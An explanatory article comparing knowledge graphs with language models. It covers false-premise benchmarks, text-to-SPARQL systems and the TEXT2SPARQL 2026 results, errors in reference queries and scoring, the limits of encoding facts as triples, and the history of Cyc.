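Current models would probably correct the question about Kennedy's suicide. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that models already handled simple false-premise questions easily, so tests now use subtler ones. On one such test, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) rejected the false premise 80% of the time, compared with 57% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview.

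Language models that reason before answering are less likely to contradict a false claim when the user's request strongly presupposes it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and wrote five requests for each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. The models failed to contradict 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% at the strongest level. Some of these failures were non-committal replies rather than agreement. A model may also write a one-sided article because the user demanded one, so failures at the strongest level don't necessarily show a lack of factual knowledge.

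Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI models, tested a more extreme case with BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of them, GPT-5.4 to 48% and some models to only 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that judged the replies, which may have raised its score. Extra reasoning often made models worse at detecting the nonsense. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive rather than question it.

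Making models more sceptical of a question's premises can backfire. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several methods for catching false premises, many of which extract the assumptions from a question and check each one. The methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones.

Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of false premises based on altered Wikidata triples, but accepted only 76% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

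Only about 13 of the 100 real chatbot questions that Wang and colleagues checked contained a false premise. Suppose each question has one premise and a checker performs as Gemini did on the Wikidata test. It would correctly reject about 12 of the 13 false premises but also reject about 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be wrong.

At this rate of false premises, simply asking the model to answer gave the best overall score. But that score gives equal weight to missing a false premise and wrongly objecting to a true one. In medicine, missing a false premise about a treatment could do far more harm than an unnecessary correction.

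Wang and colleagues trace the problem to checkers that reject whatever they can't prove, a mistake the open-world assumption is meant to prevent.

With a graph, the answer to the Kennedy question depends on how someone turns it into a query. A query for Kennedy's date of death returns 22 November 1963. The date is correct, but as a reply to the question it seems to confirm that he killed himself. If the query also requires suicide as the manner of death, the result is empty, which could equally mean that a fact is missing or that the identifier is wrong. A query for the manner of death returns "homicide", if the graph records it, and this exposes the error in the question, but someone has to think of running that query.

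Even then, "homicide" logically excludes "suicide" only if the graph has a rule that a death can't be both. People supply that rule without noticing, because they know what the words mean.

### The two senses of "semantics"

People use "semantics" in different senses when they compare graphs with language models. Those who work on graphs often say that graphs have semantics and language models don't, while others say that language models grasp meaning in a way no database does.

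For a graph, semantics usually means formal meaning, fixed by the data model. An interpretation, written I, assigns a thing to each identifier and a set of pairs of things to each relation. A triple is true if its pair is in the relation's set:

$$(s, r, o) \text{ is true under } I \quad \text{exactly when} \quad (I(s), I(o)) \in I(r).$$

A statement follows from others if it is true under every interpretation that makes all the others true. Software can therefore derive new facts or find a contradiction without relying on what the words mean.

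Formal meaning is especially useful for negation, which Hogan and colleagues describe as subtle in language but explicit in logic. "All the laureates weren't born in Europe" can mean that none of them were, or only that not all of them were. In logic these are two different formulas, with L for "is a laureate" and E for "was born in Europe":

$$\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow \neg E(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow E(x)).$$

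Blum was born in Caracas and Micali in Palermo, so the first formula is false and the second is true. An English speaker could mean either, but each formula has only one meaning.

Formal meaning leaves out a great deal, however. If someone replaced "born in" with "R17" throughout a graph, its rules and its queries, every query would still return the same people. Only the relation's label, its description and the way editors use it connect it with birth, and all three depend on ordinary language.

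For a language model, semantics usually means how words are used in actual writing. A model can learn that "where is she from?" is probably about citizenship at a passport desk and about upbringing in a conversation about accents. It can also learn that "Big Blue" is IBM, even if no editor has listed the nickname. Hogan and colleagues accept that models can capture nuances that are hard to represent in a graph. But as with the two questions about island countries, the model has no definition that fixes which answers follow from a given wording.

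Answering "Which Turing Award winners are from Latin America?" involves both meaning in use and formal meaning. Meaning in use helps to decide whether "from" covers someone who was born in Spain and grew up in Mexico. Once somebody has chosen "born in", formal meaning determines exactly which recorded laureates belong on the list.

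## How well can a language model translate a question into a graph query?

People who want an exact answer from a graph no longer have to learn SPARQL, because a language model can write the query for them, a task researchers call text-to-query. In a 2026 competition, the best system had an average F1 score between 0.72 and 0.85, depending on the graph and the language. Language models now make few mistakes in SPARQL's grammar. More often, they write a query that runs but answers a slightly different question from the one asked.

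### What the query writer has to know

Walter and Bast (2025), in *GRASP*, use the question "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" to show how much knowledge a query can require. On Wikidata, this query would answer it:

```
SELECT ?governor WHERE {
  ?governor p:P39 ?term .
  ?term ps:P39 wd:Q17989863 .
  ?term pq:P580 ?start .
  OPTIONAL { ?term pq:P582 ?end . }
  FILTER (?start <= "2011-12-31T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime &&
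    (!BOUND(?end) || ?end > "2011-12-31T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime))
}
```

P39 is the relation "position held", and Q17989863 is the office of governor of Ohio. The prefixes `p`, `ps` and `pq` lead to a statement, its main value and its qualifiers. The qualifiers here are the start and end of the term. The right answer is John Kasich.

The end date has to be optional because a sitting governor doesn't have one. Without OPTIONAL, the query would still find Kasich for 2011, since he has left office. But with a recent date it would miss a sitting governor, and someone who had tested it only on 2011 wouldn't notice the error.

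A model without access to the graph often gets the general shape of such a query right, because many published Wikidata queries are similar, but the codes are harder. Walter and Bast expect an unassisted model to invent a code for the office and "almost certainly get it wrong". Newer models may remember more codes, but probably not most of them.

Practical systems therefore give the model the relevant parts of the graph's schema, which lists its classes (kinds of thing) and relations, and often some similar questions with their finished queries. The model writes a query, the database runs it, and the system tries to repair any errors. Designers choose whether a program collects this material in advance or the model looks for it while working.

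### Preparing the context or exploring the graph

SPARQL-LLM, from the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, prepares the context. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL-LLM*, describe how it handles the question "What is the HGNC symbol for the P68871 protein". (HGNC symbols are the official short names of human genes.)

1. A language model splits the question into simpler ones, such as "Find protein", and names the classes it probably involves, here Protein and Gene.
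2. A search program retrieves the 20 most similar example questions for each part, with their queries, and the 15 most similar classes for each class the model named.
3. The language model gets all of this in one prompt and writes a query.
4. A checking program compares the query with the schema. In this case, the query used a label for a class that has no labels in the schema. The program returned an error message listing the available relations, and the model used a comment instead.
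5. The database runs the query, and the model puts the result into words.

The fourth step checks whether the query fits the schema. It can repeat, and it typically produces a working query within three rounds, but a query that fits the schema may still not fit the question.

GRASP, from the University of Freiburg, lets the model explore the graph by calling functions. The model can search for an entity or relation by name, list a few triples, or run a draft query and see up to ten rows of the result. For the Ohio question, it could search for the office, look at one governor's statements to see how Wikidata records terms of office, and then write the query. On one set of Wikidata questions, the model Qwen2.5 72B had an F1 score of 44 when it could only run queries and 62 when it could also search. ARUQULA, another agent, explores graphs in a similar way.

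An agent can start work on an unfamiliar graph with less preparation, but it is slower. On questions about a company's graph, the agent ARUQULA took about a minute, compared with 2.2 seconds for SPARQL-LLM. An agent can also miss connections in the graph. In DBLP, a graph of computer science publications, no triple links a paper directly to the papers that cite it. The connection goes through a second identifier, which the agent GRASP failed to find. GRASP also sometimes made up a relation instead of searching for one.

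A different limitation of SPARQL-LLM is that it doesn't look up individual entities. This is workable on DBpedia because most identifiers there are Wikipedia titles such as `Science_fiction`, which a model can often write without help. Even there, three of its errors came from writing a character in a title differently from the reference query, as in `Republic_of_Montenegro_(1992-2006)`. It would probably do much worse on Wikidata, where the model would need a code like Q17989863, unless someone added a lookup step.

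### The TEXT2SPARQL 2026 challenge

TEXT2SPARQL is a competition for systems that turn questions into SPARQL queries. The 2026 edition had 50 questions about DBpedia, in English and Spanish, and 50 about a private company's undocumented graph, in English and German. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of all eight entries, some of which were versions of the same system. The table shows the F1 scores of each team's best overall entry.

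| System | Language model | DBpedia, English | DBpedia, Spanish | Company, English | Company, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQL-LLM | GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ARUQULA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GRASP | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Liber AI | Claude Sonnet | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| IRIS | Qwen 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Each figure is an average over 50 questions, so chance could move it by up to about 12 points either way. SPARQL-LLM's higher score in Spanish than in English may therefore be due to chance. All its model calls cost less than $3 for 200 questions, or less than 1.5 cents each.

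Smeros and colleagues argue that preparing the context avoids the main weaknesses of agents. The challenge doesn't test this claim properly, because the systems used different language models. SPARQL-LLM ran on the full GPT-5.2, while GRASP and ARUQULA ran on "mini" models. SPARQL-LLM also had the previous year's test questions and reference queries as examples, plus two older collections for DBpedia.

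Those examples probably helped SPARQL-LLM a lot, because when the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, its score fell most without the examples. Examples help agents too. With three similar examples, GRASP's F1 score using GPT-4.1 mini rose from 46 to 71 on a Freebase test and from 72 to 80 on a Wikidata test, though by only about one point on another. Much of SPARQL-LLM's lead could therefore come from its examples and its stronger model, both of which an agent could use.

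### Why the small graph was easier

SPARQL-LLM did better on the company's graph than on DBpedia, even though a model is far more likely to have learned about DBpedia in training. The company's graph has only 13 classes and 30 relations, so its whole schema fits easily into a prompt and the model has few options to choose from.

GRASP's index contains about 54,000 DBpedia relations, many of them near-duplicates. For example, `dbp:origin` comes straight from Wikipedia's summary boxes, while `dbo:origin` belongs to DBpedia's own tidier scheme. Smeros and colleagues sorted 43 errors on the 2025 challenge's English DBpedia questions and found that 20 came from confusing relations like these.

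*CypherBench* (Feng, Papicchio and Rahman, 2024) identifies at least six Wikidata relations for when something began, including "start time", "inception", "date of official opening" and "date of first performance". A question about when an opera house "started" could reasonably be translated with any of several. Feng and colleagues propose extracting a small graph from Wikidata for each subject area, with a short schema and standard units. Each schema took them about four hours to design. A question that spans two subject areas would still need a graph that covers both.

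On the company's graph, SPARQL-LLM's accuracy rose as the model received more of the schema. On DBpedia, the amount of schema made little difference, probably because the model had already learned much of it. The company's graph had no example queries at first, so the researchers had another language model write some and threw out those that returned nothing. The simple examples helped, but the score dropped when the researchers included more complex ones, which may have contained mistakes.

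A short schema doesn't fully explain the results. Liber AI and IRIS did no better in English on the company's graph than on DBpedia, and the company questions may have been easier. Specialist questions can be much harder. On UniProt, a large database of proteins, SPARQL-LLM had an F1 score of only 0.41 using older models. Some queries in SPARQL-LLM's tests on biological databases have ten times as many patterns as those in the 2025 challenge.

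### Do newer models write better queries?

For *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), Soru and Oyewale of Liber AI ran the same simple agent with six models on the 2025 DBpedia questions. Accuracy ranged from 15% for Gemma 3 27B to 23% for Qwen 3.5 122B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 21%.

A language model then revised the agent's instructions and code, while DeepSeek v3.2 still wrote the queries. Over nine versions, accuracy never rose above 22%. The agent chose the right relations at most 31% of the time, while its score for operations such as counting was around 80% or higher throughout. Choosing the right relations was the main obstacle, and switching models helped little. All these scores are artificially low, however, because some reference queries were wrong.

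*Delegate or Pay* (Terrenzi and Ayvaz, 2026) reports more recent results from November. Instead of writing a complete query, its agent uses one language model to plan the route through Freebase a step at a time and a second, cheaper model to pick from the options at each step. To find Inter Milan's head coach, the second model chose the manager relation from 199 possibilities. It then narrowed 73 manager records to three and picked Walter Mazzarri, the most recent coach in Freebase's old data.

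With GLM-5.3-Flash as the planner, the agent scored 89.7% on WebQSP, a set of fairly simple questions, and 81.6% on the harder ComplexWebQuestions. In a version with a smaller second model, replacing the planner with GLM-5.3, a model more than twice as large, did not improve the WebQSP score. The agent had an advantage over the TEXT2SPARQL systems because the researchers gave it the correct starting entity for every question, so it didn't have to link entities itself.

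Both studies suggest that a better way of choosing relations would help more than a somewhat larger model, but neither tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### A wrong query that runs perfectly

One of the 2025 DBpedia questions was "When did the Apollo 11 mission land on the moon?" The organisers' reference query was essentially this:

```
SELECT ?d WHERE { dbr:Apollo_11 dbo:launchDate ?d . }
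```

The query returns the launch date, 16 July 1969, but the landing was on 20 July. Its syntax is valid, it identifies the right mission, and launch dates are normally recorded for space missions, so a program that checks the query against the schema would accept it. A user who vaguely remembers "July 1969" would have no reason to doubt the result.

Rerunning a saved query won't reveal that it is wrong, because it returns the same answer every time. When a language model answers from memory, a wrong answer may change between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's did for Adam Kalai's birthday, which can alert the user to the error.

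SPARQL-LLM used `dbo:landingDate` instead, which Smeros and colleagues count as correct. But Apollo 11 landed twice, first on the Moon and then in the Pacific on 24 July, and Wikipedia's summary boxes for space missions normally use "landing date" for the return to Earth. If DBpedia copied that value, SPARQL-LLM's query is wrong too.

### Checking queries and correcting only some of them

In *GGC* (July 2026), Yang, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small language model to write queries for a graph about films, and it got 90.2% of 31,570 test questions right. Of its 3,085 failures, 78% were errors of meaning, which produce no error message, and 21% were errors of syntax. In the remaining 1%, the reference query was wrong. A system that repairs queries only after an error message would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

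GGC stands for Generator-Gate-Corrector. The generator writes a query. The gate, a separate small model, estimates from the question and the query whether the query is wrong. The corrector rewrites only the queries that the gate flags. Yang and colleagues trained the gate on the generator's own queries, labelled right or wrong.

About 98 of every 1,000 queries were wrong at first. The gate flagged about 90 of these, along with three correct queries. After correction, 17 were wrong, an accuracy of 98.3%.

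Sending every query to the corrector gave an accuracy of just 92.3% and took nearly twice as long. The corrector breaks some good queries. For a question about dramas starring Matthias Schoenaerts, the original query correctly used the relation `starred_actors`, but the corrector changed it to `directed_by`. If the corrector repaired as many bad queries in this test as it did with the gate, it must have broken about 60 good ones in every 1,000.

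Yang and colleagues also tried running each query first and giving the gate the outcome. This raised accuracy by less than half a point, because a wrong query usually returns a result that looks normal.

GGC would probably do less well elsewhere. The generator trained on more than 12,000 questions from the same collection as the test, and the graph uses readable names, so the model never had to find a code. A new graph or a different generator might need a newly trained gate. On a second set of questions, about scientific papers, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.5% after the researchers left out 43 questions whose reference queries would not run. (The paper's text gives 80.7% and 91.6%, which don't match its table.)

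General-purpose models can also check queries without special training. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) tested five models, mostly from early 2025, on 75 queries with deliberate faults, such as a reversed relation or an actor who "EATS" a film. The models caught between 68% and 89% of the faulty queries. When given 15 correct queries, two models flagged none as faulty, while DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged seven.

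These models were given only the query, not the question, so they would have had no basis for flagging the Apollo 11 query, because looking up a launch date is ordinary. The user is better placed to catch this mistake, so Pusch and colleagues' system explains each query in plain language. In one example, a user asked who wrote "graphclust" and got an empty result. The explanation showed that the query had looked for a publication. The user replied that graphclust was a software package, and the corrected query returned Tabea Rebafka.

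Users can check a query by reading a model's explanation only if the explanation is accurate. The models' one-sentence summaries were correct and complete for only 52–77% of the queries. Many of the faulty summaries left out a year, so a user could approve a query without learning, for example, that it covered only films released after 2000.

### How scoring can mislead

Most tests compare a system's answer with a reference answer, which can be too narrow or wrong. This can have a large effect on scores in SimpleQuestions, one of the tests in *Delegate or Pay*, because people wrote each question from a single triple and only the object of that triple counts as correct. If the question is "name a film directed by X", the system has to name the one film the annotator had in mind.

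Terrenzi and Ayvaz rescored their agent's answers, accepting any object the graph gives for the same subject and relation. They grouped the questions by the size of the largest result set the agent retrieved, which is roughly the number of possible answers.

| Possible answers | Questions | Match the annotator's choice | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 710 | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 6–100 | 134 | 64.2% | 81.3% |
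| More than 100 | 156 | 9.0% | 80.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 73.9% | 87.6% |

For questions with more than 100 possible answers, the usual score measures little more than whether the agent happened to guess the annotator's choice. The scoring can also be too lenient, because a list counts as correct if it includes the annotator's answer. Of the agent's 739 answers counted as correct, 230 were lists of this kind.

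Terrenzi and Ayvaz also inspected 50 ComplexWebQuestions answers that had been marked wrong and found that 26 were not the agent's fault. For example, the reference answer for Charlie Hunnam's most recent film was *Pacific Rim*, but the agent gave *Crimson Peak*, which came out later. If about half of all the recorded errors were like this, the agent's real accuracy would be about 91% instead of 82%. It could also be lower than 91%, because nobody inspected the answers marked correct.

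The 2025 DBpedia questions had similar flaws. Of the 43 errors that Smeros and colleagues examined, 11 came from bad reference queries. One was supposed to find the country with the highest population but didn't require the result to be a country. It returned Mudikandam, an Indian village that DBpedia listed as having 9.2 quintillion inhabitants. SPARQL-LLM's query correctly required a country, but it returned the Commonwealth of Nations, which DBpedia had wrongly classified as one.

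Another question was how many unique authors have written science fiction novels. The reference query returned 2,892, while the query from Liber AI's agent, which used a different relation for genre, returned 1,116. Soru and Oyewale consider both queries arguably correct, but the agent's is closer to the question because it counts each author once. The reference query counts an author again for every book, because its DISTINCT applies to the finished count instead of the authors. Neither query checks that the works are novels.

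The layout of a result can affect its score. The TEXT2SPARQL scoring program puts all the columns of a result into one list. If a query returns every correct item with its name in a second column, half of the list counts as wrong, and F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. This may have lowered GRASP's precision, which was only 0.44 on the company's graph in English, compared with a recall of 0.80. Walter and Bast's own tests ignore extra columns.

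Soru and Oyewale also suggest comparing the text of the queries. *T2S-Metrics* (2026) found that no system in the 2025 challenge reproduced any of the reference queries for the company's graph word for word, so an exact comparison would not distinguish between the systems. A looser measure of similarity would give partial credit for nearly correct queries, but it would also give a high score to the Apollo 11 query with the launch date, because that query differs from SPARQL-LLM's version mainly in the name of one relation.

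## Which facts can be written down as graph statements, and which resist it?

Even a correct query finds nothing if the fact is not in the graph. Often nobody has entered it yet, but some facts are hard to write as statements at all. Suchanek and Luu's examples include common sense about everyday objects, how things usually are, processes, causes and hypotheses.

Five tests separate most facts that are hard to write as graph statements from those that fit easily. The tests combine points that researchers make separately, mostly about Wikidata.

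1. People can identify the things the fact is about. Caracas can have a code, but the mood in a dressing room at half-time has no obvious one.
2. The relation has an agreed meaning. Two editors will normally fill in "born in" the same way, which is much less likely with "influenced by".
3. The value has a type and, if it is a measurement, a unit. Wikidata's dates can be exact to the day or much vaguer, though an archived version of Wikidata's glossary rules out hours and minutes.
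4. A source can settle it. A birth certificate can settle a birthplace, but no document can settle whether a stunning football goal is a work of art.
5. Its context fits in a few qualifiers. A boiling point needs only the pressure.

A fact that fails one of these may still be worth storing after some reworking. The examples below run from easy to hard, with any qualifiers in square brackets. Each shows how an editor could encode the fact, but Wikidata's own entry may differ.

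### From a capital city to a lost final

```
(Venezuela, capital, Caracas)
```

This passes all five tests, though "capital" needs a definition in a few places. Bolivia's constitution names Sucre as the capital, but the government sits in La Paz.

A term of office needs dates:

```
(Bill Clinton, position held, President of the United States)
  [start time: 20 January 1993, end time: 20 January 2001]
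```

The dates of a term in office have to be attached to the statement that Clinton held that office, not to Clinton himself, because he was both governor of Arkansas and president. GPTKB, a graph that researchers extracted from a language model, gets this wrong on its page *Sir William Jefferson Clinton*, which lists "term end" dates in 1981 and 1992 without the office each one refers to.

Falquet and Aljalbout give a population figure, to which one can add the method:

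```
(Peoria, population, 190,985)
  [point in time: 1 April 2020, determination method: census]
```

This Peoria is in Arizona. The better-known one, in Illinois, has about 113,000 people, and only the identifier distinguishes them. The meaning of the relation also matters, because a city's population may or may not include its suburbs. Another example records that a place called Řepka had 13 houses in 1980, with a qualifier showing that the figure counts only permanently inhabited ones. When a new census comes out, editors should add a statement and leave the old one alone. Wikidata's help page warns against deprecating values just because they are out of date, since the old figure is still true of its own year.

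Clinton's occupations are harder. EntityFacts' *Bill Clinton*, a page that displays Wikidata's data, lists ten of them, including these two:

```
(Bill Clinton, occupation, politician)
(Bill Clinton, occupation, saxophonist)
```

Both entries are defensible, but listing them together gives a career and a hobby equal weight, because "occupation" could mean paid work or anything a person is known for doing. An editor could give "politician" the preferred rank, but a simple query would then skip the other nine occupations, and a search for presidents who had been lawyers would miss him.

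Ranks were not designed to mark the main value, since "preferred" marks the most current or best supported one. It would be better to record Bill Clinton's saxophone playing under a narrower relation, as in (Bill Clinton, instrument, saxophone), so that nobody has to decide whether it was his occupation.

A known absence fails the test about values, because a triple needs something in its third position. Elizabeth I of England had no children, and an editor could record this in two ways:

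```
(Elizabeth I, child, no value)
(Elizabeth I, number of children, 0)
```

A query for childless monarchs has to check for both. Absences are also hard to source, because biographies seldom list what a person did not have. The number of true absences is practically unlimited; for example, Elizabeth was not born in Caracas. *Wikinegata* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) therefore ranks possible absences by comparing each entity with similar ones, to find those worth mentioning. This method can only suggest candidates, because a fact missing from an open-world graph may be true but unrecorded.

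With a disputed territory, no source can settle the matter:

```
(Falkland Islands, country, United Kingdom)
  [statement disputed by: Argentina]
(Falkland Islands, country, Argentina)
  [statement disputed by: United Kingdom]
```

When two countries claim the same islands, Wikidata's guidance is that community consensus decides which country to record, while editors can add other views with qualifiers and sources. If there is a consensus, editors mark that value as preferred, but a simple query then returns one country and no sign of a dispute. If editors leave the ranks equal, the query returns both countries, and a program that adds up territory by country will count the islands twice.

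When a fact is disputed, a graph can record the parties' positions instead. Both governments should accept the statements (Falkland Islands, administered by, United Kingdom) and (Falkland Islands, territory claimed by, Argentina). These statements don't settle whose islands they are, but they show the user why that question has no simple answer.

Museums have the same difficulty with paintings. *Madonna with the Blue Diadem* was once thought to be by Raphael. In Wikidata, the attribution to Gianfrancesco Penni now has preferred rank, and the one to Raphael has normal rank. The statement that *The Scream* is Expressionist also has normal rank, but in that case the statement is still accepted. A statement's rank therefore means little until it is compared with the ranks of the alternatives. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* found attribution debates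 recorded for only 0.4% of Wikidata's visual artworks, against 8.5% in RKD, a specialist catalogue of Dutch art. The researchers suspect that the procedures for recording them are too difficult and ambiguous. That probably explains part of the gap, but the two collections also cover different art, and Dutch paintings may have more doubtful attributions than the average artwork in Wikidata.

The last example is a question from Hogan and colleagues: why did New Zealand lose the 2023 Rugby World Cup final? The result is easy to encode. South Africa won 12–11. The reason might look like this:

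```
(New Zealand's defeat, has cause, Sam Cane's red card)
(New Zealand's defeat, has cause, Richie Mo'unga's missed conversion)
(New Zealand's defeat, has cause, Jordie Barrett's missed penalty)
```

To pass the first test, somebody has to create identifiers for a defeat, a card and two kicks, which is tedious but possible. Defining "has cause" is much harder. If it means that New Zealand would have won otherwise, with everything else unchanged, then both missed kicks qualify, because the margin was one point, a conversion is worth two and a penalty three. But so does each of South Africa's four penalty goals. The red card is harder to judge, because New Zealand played the whole second half with 14 men and won that half 5–0.

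A definition strict enough for a database therefore produces a long list of causes, most of them uninteresting. A person who asks why New Zealand lost wants to know which of those causes mattered, and how much. No source can settle that, and the reasons for preferring one cause to another would not fit in a few qualifiers. Hogan and colleagues expect search engines and language models to answer such questions better, at least for well-known events, because people usually explain causes in prose.

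Some causes do fit in a graph. The qualifiers that Falquet and Aljalbout classify as causal include "cause of death" and "end cause", which can record that a marriage ended in divorce. A graph can hold these causes because a doctor or a court has already picked one from a standard list and signed a document, which nobody does for the result of a rugby match.

### What it costs to stretch a triple

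Many facts that look too complicated for a triple just have more than two parties. Weikum (2018) uses Usain Bolt's Olympic victories, where a complete fact has five parts: the athlete, the medal, the year, the event and the time. Bolt won the 200 metres in 2008 in 19.30 seconds and the 100 metres in 2016 in 9.81 seconds. Suppose someone splits these two facts into triples about Bolt:

- Bolt, won gold in, 2008 and 2016
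- Bolt, won gold at, 200 metres and 100 metres
- Bolt, winning time, 19.30 seconds and 9.81 seconds

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to combine a year, an event and a time, and nothing in these triples rules out any of them, including a 100 metres in 19.30 seconds. The usual solution is to give each victory its own identifier and attach all five parts to it. Finding the time then takes a longer query:

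```
SELECT ?time WHERE {
  ?win :athlete :Bolt .
  ?win :year    2008 .
  ?win :event   :Sprint200m .
  ?win :time    ?time .
}
```

Whoever writes a query has to know that the graph stores victories as separate things and what their parts are called. Entering the data is also harder. Weikum points out that a news report often gives only some of the parts. For example, one sentence gives the distance and the time while another gives the year and the time, and software has to work out that they describe the same race.

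Statements about other statements are harder to write in a graph. Suchanek (2020), in *The Need to Move beyond Triples*, wants graphs to record why something is true, that it is not true, or that people mainly believe it. The slides for the paper use the example of Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which reported that parents had linked the start of their children's symptoms to vaccination. Vaccination rates fell sharply in the controversy that followed, and in 2011 the *BMJ* detailed how Wakefield had faked some of the data.

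Even the first sentence of this story has one claim inside another:

```
S1: (vaccination, caused, symptoms)
S2: (parents, said, S1)
S3: (Wakefield's paper, reported, S2)
```

The graph should assert only S3. If S1 were added as an ordinary triple, a query for causes of the symptoms would return vaccination as a fact. Plain RDF can describe S1 and S2 without asserting them, by giving each an identifier and three triples for its subject, relation and object. With S3, that makes seven triples for only the start of the story. The NoRDF project at Télécom Paris set out to extract claims, causes and events like these on a large scale and let software reason with them, which the project described as beyond mainstream methods.

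Rules save work by deriving statements that nobody has to enter, but they have to respect the context of the statements they use. Suppose a graph has these two:

```
(A, spouse, B)                       [1975 to 1982]
(B, position held, prime minister)   [1980 to 1990]
```

A rule that ignores the dates makes A a prime minister's spouse for ever. Falquet and Aljalbout propose rules that first check whether the two periods overlap and then attach the overlap to the conclusion:

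$$[1975, 1982] \cap [1980, 1990] = [1980, 1982].$$

Recording when a fact holds works well if editors enter dates consistently. But they can enter a period as a start and an end, a start and a duration, or with no dates at all. Wikidata gives the Eiffel Tower three floors and the Aletsch Glacier a thickness of 900 metres, both without dates. The number of floors has been right throughout the tower's life, but the thickness will become wrong as the glacier melts, and a rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

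Each of these extensions adds something for editors to learn. Falquet and Aljalbout found 1,357 properties that editors legitimately use as qualifiers and another 881 that they use as qualifiers against Wikidata's constraints. Only 148 of the 300 most important qualifiers have a description that mentions their use as qualifiers. One editor complains on Wikimedia Phabricator that most new users don't notice ranks, and that some delete wrong values when they should deprecate them.

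A larger vocabulary also makes queries harder for a language model to write correctly. On DBpedia, confusion between similar relations was already the most common source of error, and finer distinctions would give the model more relations to confuse.

### Is the limit in the facts or in the triples?

Hasan argues in *The allure and failure of knowledge graphs* that graphs work best for "honest-to-god facts", those with the least room for interpretation, and that the rest of the world is so "mushy" that only large, mushy models can capture it. The evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of Google's move to AI-written summaries and Hasan's impression that these answer most of the searches friends make.

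A fact that takes interpretation can still be written as a graph statement if somebody with recognised authority has already done the interpreting. Counting a city's population takes a lot of interpretation, such as deciding whether to include students who live there in term time or people without a fixed address. The figure still works as a graph statement because the census office has made those decisions and a qualifier can point to the census. The same is true of a cause of death. Nobody has that recognised authority to settle which country a disputed territory belongs to or why a team lost a final.

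Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the limit in the triples. They call languages as narrow as those of knowledge graphs "baby-talk" and argue that a richer logic can hold more or less anything people say. One of their examples is the pair "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and they do not all share one mother. Logic makes the difference explicit through the order of "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀):

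$$\exists x\, \forall y\, (\text{Swede}(y) \rightarrow \text{king}(x, y)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall y\, (\text{Swede}(y) \rightarrow \exists x\, \text{mother}(x, y)).$$

Plain triples can name the king or mother of each Swede in the graph, but they can't state that every Swede has a king or that every Swede has a mother. Ontology languages, which add general rules to a graph, can express some statements of this kind. They are much less useful for sentences about what one government wants another to worry about, which Lenat and Marcus find in any newspaper.

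Their evidence is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. It began with a format much like today's knowledge graphs, but within a few years the team decided this was too weak and moved to a logic that allows statements about other statements.

To see how Cyc works, take a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? No text needs to say so. Cyc can use rules such as these:

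- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- People love their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- If someone you love accomplishes something significant, it makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program assumes the person is not smiling and combines the rules with the facts until it reaches a contradiction. It then concludes that the person is smiling, and it can print every step. Most of the rules are true only by default, so the result is a strong argument, not a proof. Cyc often builds arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Many steps are more reliable than that (a daughter is always a child, for example), but long chains of common-sense rules can still be unreliable.

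Cyc has two further devices that graphs mostly lack. First, it groups assertions into about 10,000 named contexts, so Jedi can exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world one. An assertion in the 2023 context doesn't need its own date, whereas in Wikidata every statement carries its own qualifiers. Second, Cyc keeps the arguments for and against a conclusion and gives precedence to the more specific ones. Lenat and Marcus imagine Fred, a Spaniard in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc will conclude that Fred probably does too. Spanish is actually the main language at home in Vitoria, so Cyc would reach the wrong answer by reasoning correctly from a false premise.

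### What forty years of Cyc showed

According to Lenat and Marcus, the Cyc knowledge base took 2,000 person-years to build and grew to tens of millions of assertions. Liu gives figures of 30 million rules and 200 million dollars in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project. Together, these figures come to about 15,000 assertions per person-year and a cost of nearly 7 dollars per assertion, although the money also paid for the software that reasons with them.

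Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that its owner's secrecy made matters worse. The original plan, according to a passage from Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), was that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading and to run its own experiments. Lenat (1995) thought the project was nearing that transition and had very high hopes for the next ten years, but the transition didn't happen.

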